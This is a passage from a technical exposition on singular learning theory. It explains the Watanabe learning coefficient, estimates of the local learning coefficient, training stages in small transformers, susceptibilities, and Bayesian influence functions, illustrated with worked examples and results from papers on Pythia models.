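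These examples go wrong by counting every weight. MacKay's own formula uses the actual curvatures plus weight decay, so a direction without curvature adds no penalty, and the result is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise. But this formula can also fail, even for a network with just two weights.

A Gaussian approximation at the posterior's peak can fail even for a network with two weights, y = abx. Suppose the noise has variance one, x² averages one, a and b have independent Gaussian priors with variance one, and the best-fitting slope is zero. With n data points, a nonzero slope ab lowers the log likelihood by n a²b²/2. The best fits therefore lie on a cross, where a = 0 or b = 0, and the Gaussian prior, which acts as weight decay, puts the posterior's peak at its centre. The second derivatives of a²b² are all zero there, so the approximation treats both weights as undetermined by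 the data. It gives an Occam factor of one, meaning no penalty, even though the posterior narrows around the arms of the cross as data accumulate.

The table gives the evidence divided by the best-fit likelihood. The last column is for a model with two inputs, y = ax₁ + bx₂, in which the data determine each weight separately.

| Examples | y = abx, exact | y = abx, Gaussian at the peak | y = ax₁ + bx₂, exact |
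|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0061 | 1 | 0.000001 |

BIC gives almost the same values for y = abx as for the model with two separate weights, so its penalty for y = abx is much too large. The Gaussian approximation leaves the penalty out.

### Watanabe's learning coefficient

Watanabe proved that for singular models, under certain technical conditions, the log evidence takes the form

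log P(D | H) ≈ log (best-fit likelihood) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n.

The number λ is the learning coefficient (unrelated to the curvatures λ_i in earlier formulas), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Both come from V(ε), the volume of weight space, weighted by the prior, in which the average loss per example is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). With n examples, most of the posterior lies on settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, so V(1/n) determines the Occam factor.

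For y = abx, the average loss is within ε of its minimum when |ab| < t, where t = √(2ε). In the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, this region has area 4t(1 + log 1/t). The area shrinks as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. If the data determined the two weights separately, λ would be 1. If the true slope were 0.25, the best settings would form the smooth curve ab = 0.25, and the data would constrain the weights only in the direction across the curve. λ would still be ½, but m would be 1.

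When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, each direction in which it rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, however steep the rise. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when one halves an already small error tolerance.

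Unlike k, λ depends on the data as well as the architecture. Researchers have derived it for only a few kinds of model, because doing so takes difficult algebraic geometry.

### Stages in the training of a small transformer

Lau and colleagues estimate λ from samples. In the discussion of cold posteriors, sampling a Gaussian posterior at temperature T raised the training criterion by kT/2 on average. Dividing this by T gives k/2, the learning coefficient of a model whose weights are all determined. For a singular model, the same calculation gives an estimate of λ:

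λ̂ = (n/T) × (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

L is the average loss per example, w* contains the trained weights, and Lau and colleagues set T to log n. They sample from a distribution proportional to

exp(−(n/T) L(w) − (κ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The second term acts like weight decay, but it pulls the weights towards w* instead of zero. The constant κ sets how close the samples stay to the trained network, which is why the result is called a local learning coefficient (LLC). A noisy-gradient sampler makes the method practical for large networks.

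Lau and colleagues first tested the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator on deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the weights have many redundancies. The true learning coefficient is known for these networks, and the estimates were accurate with up to 100 million weights. In the image classifier ResNet-18, larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss was close to zero in most runs. The true LLC is unknown for ResNet-18, so only comparisons between similar networks are meaningful.

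Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the training of a small language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The model was a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with two layers and about three million weights. Each layer had eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

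The theory suggests why the LLC might mark stages of training. Suppose two regions of weight space contain good solutions, and the first has a loss lower by 0.01 per example but an LLC higher by 10. With n examples, most of the posterior probability lies in the first region once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and the shift from the second region is quick. This describes Bayesian inference with a growing data set. Hoogland and colleagues used it as an analogy for gradient descent, where the number of training steps grows instead.

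The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points in training, running 20 chains of 200 sampling steps at each point. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a boundary wherever the LLC briefly stopped changing. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure between the boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed | How the researchers measured it |
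|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict from the current token alone | Compared its predictions with counts of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position | Measured its loss on such sequences, and removed the position information |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token | Measured attention on artificial sequences |
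| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer | Measured attention on sequences with a repeated token |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | |

Induction heads and the previous-token heads together form what researchers call the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains an unusual name that spans several tokens, the previous-token heads record which token came before each part of it. When the first part appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed it earlier and raises the probability of that token coming next.

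The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with different random starting weights. In three of the runs, the last stage split into two. This is good evidence that the method finds something repeatable in this architecture, although the stage boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

The match between stages and abilities is weaker evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after finding the stage boundaries, and a transformer changes in many ways during its first 17,000 steps. They did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, and they called for research on the question. They also did not explain why the LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, when the theory usually describes transitions to higher values.

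### How parts of a model respond to data

An LLC for the whole network does not show which part has changed. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a single part responds when the training data shift slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code.

One could find out by retraining on the altered data, but a property of probability distributions makes this unnecessary. Suppose a fraction h of the data now comes from the new source, and let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The change multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−(n/T) h ΔL(w)), up to a constant, so settings that suit the new source become more probable. For any quantity φ(w), differentiating its average with respect to h at h = 0 gives

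d⟨φ⟩/dh = −(n/T) Cov(φ, ΔL).

Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as −Cov(φ, ΔL), where the covariance is computed from weights sampled for the original data. For an attention head, φ is the increase in the overall loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values.

The new source can also be a single token in its context, such as a closing bracket after some text in brackets. If changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make the bracket less probable, the susceptibility is negative after subtracting the head's average over all tokens, and Baker and colleagues describe the head as expressing the pattern. If such changes make the bracket more probable, the susceptibility is positive and they describe the head as suppressing the pattern.

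Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of a three-million-weight transformer like Hoogland's, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets. Earlier research had identified the model's induction circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's output and measuring how much worse the model performs. To see whether susceptibilities would reveal the same circuit, they applied principal component analysis to each layer.

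The first component was nearly the same for every head and mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The second component separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs examined, so the separation is unlikely to be an accident. But this component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other, and without the earlier ablations it would have been hard to know that it deserved attention. A third component was related to heads that match brackets, though less clearly.

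For individual tokens, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. So ablation supports their grouping of the heads, but not their description of a head as expressing or suppressing a particular token.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights. They calculated the susceptibility of every attention head to each of 780,000 tokens in context, then used an automatic procedure to group tokens that produced similar responses. The theory implies that tokens will group together if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. The procedure found 510 clusters, most of them easy to describe. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, another the commas in lists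 of email addresses, and another the endings of contractions, such as "'ve" and "'m".

Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many rarely active parts. Half the clusters had a matching feature. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so a match shows that two methods found the same pattern in two different models. A missing match is harder to interpret, because neither method gives a complete list of what a model has learned. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

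These clusters show which distinctions the model relies on, but not how it makes them. *Patterning* (2026) proposes using the same relation in reverse, to choose data changes that would alter a model's structure in a desired way. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this to biases in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. It samples around the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model.

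### Tracing a prediction to training examples

For neural networks, the usual substitute for a Gaussian process's exact weights on the training targets is an influence function, which estimates how a quantity φ would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let g_φ be the gradient of φ with respect to the weights, g_i the gradient of example i's loss, and H the matrix of curvatures of the total training loss. The classical influence is

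−g_φᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

The gradient g_i gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights, H⁻¹ determines how far they would move, and g_φ gives the effect of that movement on φ. In a singular model, H has no inverse because some directions have no curvature, and the weights could move any distance along them. Practitioners therefore add a constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

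Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace this formula with a covariance over sampled weights:

influence of example i on φ = −Cov(ℓ_i(w), φ(w))

Here ℓ_i is the example's loss, and φ is usually the loss on the prediction being explained. This is the same identity as for susceptibilities, with a single training example in place of the new data source, so Baker and colleagues describe influence functions as a special case of susceptibilities.

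For example, suppose ten measurements with noise variance 1 have a mean of 5, and one of them is 14. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true value is a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 0.1. The influence of the high measurement on the estimate is its distance from the mean times this variance, or 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which matches the classical formula. Removing it should therefore lower the estimate to about 4.1. The mean of the other nine is 4.0.

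The two agree because the posterior is Gaussian and φ is linear. More generally, under a Gaussian approximation to the local distribution, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is −g_φᵀ(H + κI)⁻¹g_i, the classical formula with damping constant κ. This closely resembles gᵀA⁻¹g in MacKay's error bars, but it uses two different gradients to measure how much a prediction and an example's loss vary together. Sampling also includes higher-order effects and does not require the curvature matrix.

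Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan's group in Japan had already derived a related result in *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses Bayesian principles to describe how sensitive a model is to changes in its training data, and shows that several existing sensitivity measures are special cases of its equation. Nickl, Xu and colleagues could use sensitivities estimated during training to predict how well the model would do on new data. Kreer and colleagues instead sample around a finished set of weights, which requires a separate computation but can be done for any model whose weights are available.

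Kreer and colleagues tested how well the estimated influences predict the results of retraining. They retrained a small image classifier, with two million weights, 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each subset, they predicted the losses on test images by adding up the influences of the examples it contained. They then calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading classical method that uses a refined Kronecker-factored approximation. The Bayesian method was slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones, and took about five times as long.

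The scores also varied substantially between repetitions, and the scores of the different methods rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture what a single example contributes. There is therefore better evidence that their method agrees with EK-FAC than that either method is accurate.

For language, they fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, again with 100 retrainings, each on about half the data.

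| Method | Correlation with retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Similarity of gradients (no curvature) | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The researchers' Bayesian method currently predicts the results of retraining less well than multiplying two gradients does, even with the best sampler settings they found in a wide search. They attribute the gap to immature sampling methods for language models, and they may be right.

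They also applied the sampling method to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. The method can measure the influence of each token on every other token at once, and it found strong relations between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and "goals". When they measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC in the largest models. The results for these models look sensible, but there is no evidence that they predict what retraining would do, because retraining at this size would have taken too much computation.

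Classical influence functions remain in use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to the learning of grammar. It notes that, for a neural network, they approximate the effect of changing how much a training example counts while the network stays near its current weights and predictions, rather than the effect of full retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type of attribution method may give an incomplete view of which data mattered.

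### How far the samples move

All three measurements depend on κ, T and the size of the sampling steps. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that, when the loss is quadratic, the LLC estimate has a simple form. If h_i are the curvatures of (n/T)L at the trained weights, then

λ̂ = ½ Σ_i h_i/(h_i + κ).

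This is half of γ, MacKay's effective number of parameters, with κ in place of α. In the earlier example of three weights with curvatures 100, 10 and 0.1, the true learning coefficient is 1.5 because the loss rises quadratically in all three directions. The estimate is 1.45 when κ = 0.01, 1.0 when κ = 1, and 0.30 when κ = 100. It approaches the true value only when the samples can move far enough for the weakest curvature to affect them. In a real network, samples that move that far may reach a region where the loss is no longer quadratic, or leave the solution altogether.

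*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows this dependence. For one trained model, the estimated LLC changed steadily with the logarithm of κ, so estimates must be compared at the same sampler settings. Hoogland and colleagues kept the settings constant throughout each training run, which makes the shape of their curve more reliable than its height. Kreer and colleagues used values of κ from 300 to 50,000 in different experiments. They found that their scores on images were stable over a wide range of settings, provided the loss settled during sampling, but their scores on language were not. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still lists the choice of settings as an open problem.

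The formula also leaves open what the LLC adds to γ. In a second, smaller transformer, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the sum of the curvatures and with the largest curvatures. These two summaries missed three of the transformer's four stage boundaries, but unlike γ, they depend mostly on a few steep directions. Comparing the LLC with γ would have been a fairer test of whether MacKay's γ is enough.

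Unlike a Bayesian model average, samples drawn near w* describe only the surroundings of a single trained network. Their distribution is centred on w*, which training has already fitted to the data, so the pull towards w* is not a prior in the usual sense. Such samples are reasonable for studying that particular network, but less suitable for predicting the result of retraining from new random weights, which may end at a different solution. In the Pythia-14M experiment, though, every retraining started from the same pretrained weights, so this limitation cannot easily explain the low score, and poor sampling is the more likely cause.

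Even the local distribution may be hard to explore. Each of Hoogland's chains took 200 steps, while Izmailov and colleagues needed about 70,000 steps to draw one sample from a full posterior. A small neighbourhood needs less exploration, but successive samples from a short chain still resemble one another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which uses Bayesian influence alongside a classical method, does not compare the sizes of scores from different points in training, because the neighbourhood changes as the model learns.

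### A test against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran an independent test on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. They chose a task with a known algorithm, matching nested brackets of four types, and studied all 154 versions of the model saved during training. The final version predicted the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are also legal at most of the points tested.

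They first identified a five-stage circuit using only interventions. They then measured the local geometry of each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the larger processing blocks between them) and compared the two sets of results.

With standard settings, the usual sampler moved each of this model's weights by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull and not the data. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same. Their finding casts doubt on earlier measurements in large models, since a sampler that moves too far describes damaged networks instead of the trained one. How much it affects each earlier study depends on that study's settings.

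A component's total curvature and the effect of removing it tended to change together between one saved version of the model and the next. The median rank correlation between these changes, after adjusting for other variables, was 0.51, and the result held on a separate set of inputs. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so total curvature does little to identify the components that matter for brackets. A count of well-determined directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in causal effect across the components as a group, but not the growth of a component already in the circuit.

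Curvature and causal effect should be somewhat related, because a component that strongly affects the predictions also constrains its own weights. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change. They established how each component handles brackets by replacing parts of its output and observing the predictions. Similarly, ablations had already identified the induction circuit before Baker and colleagues looked for it in their susceptibilities.
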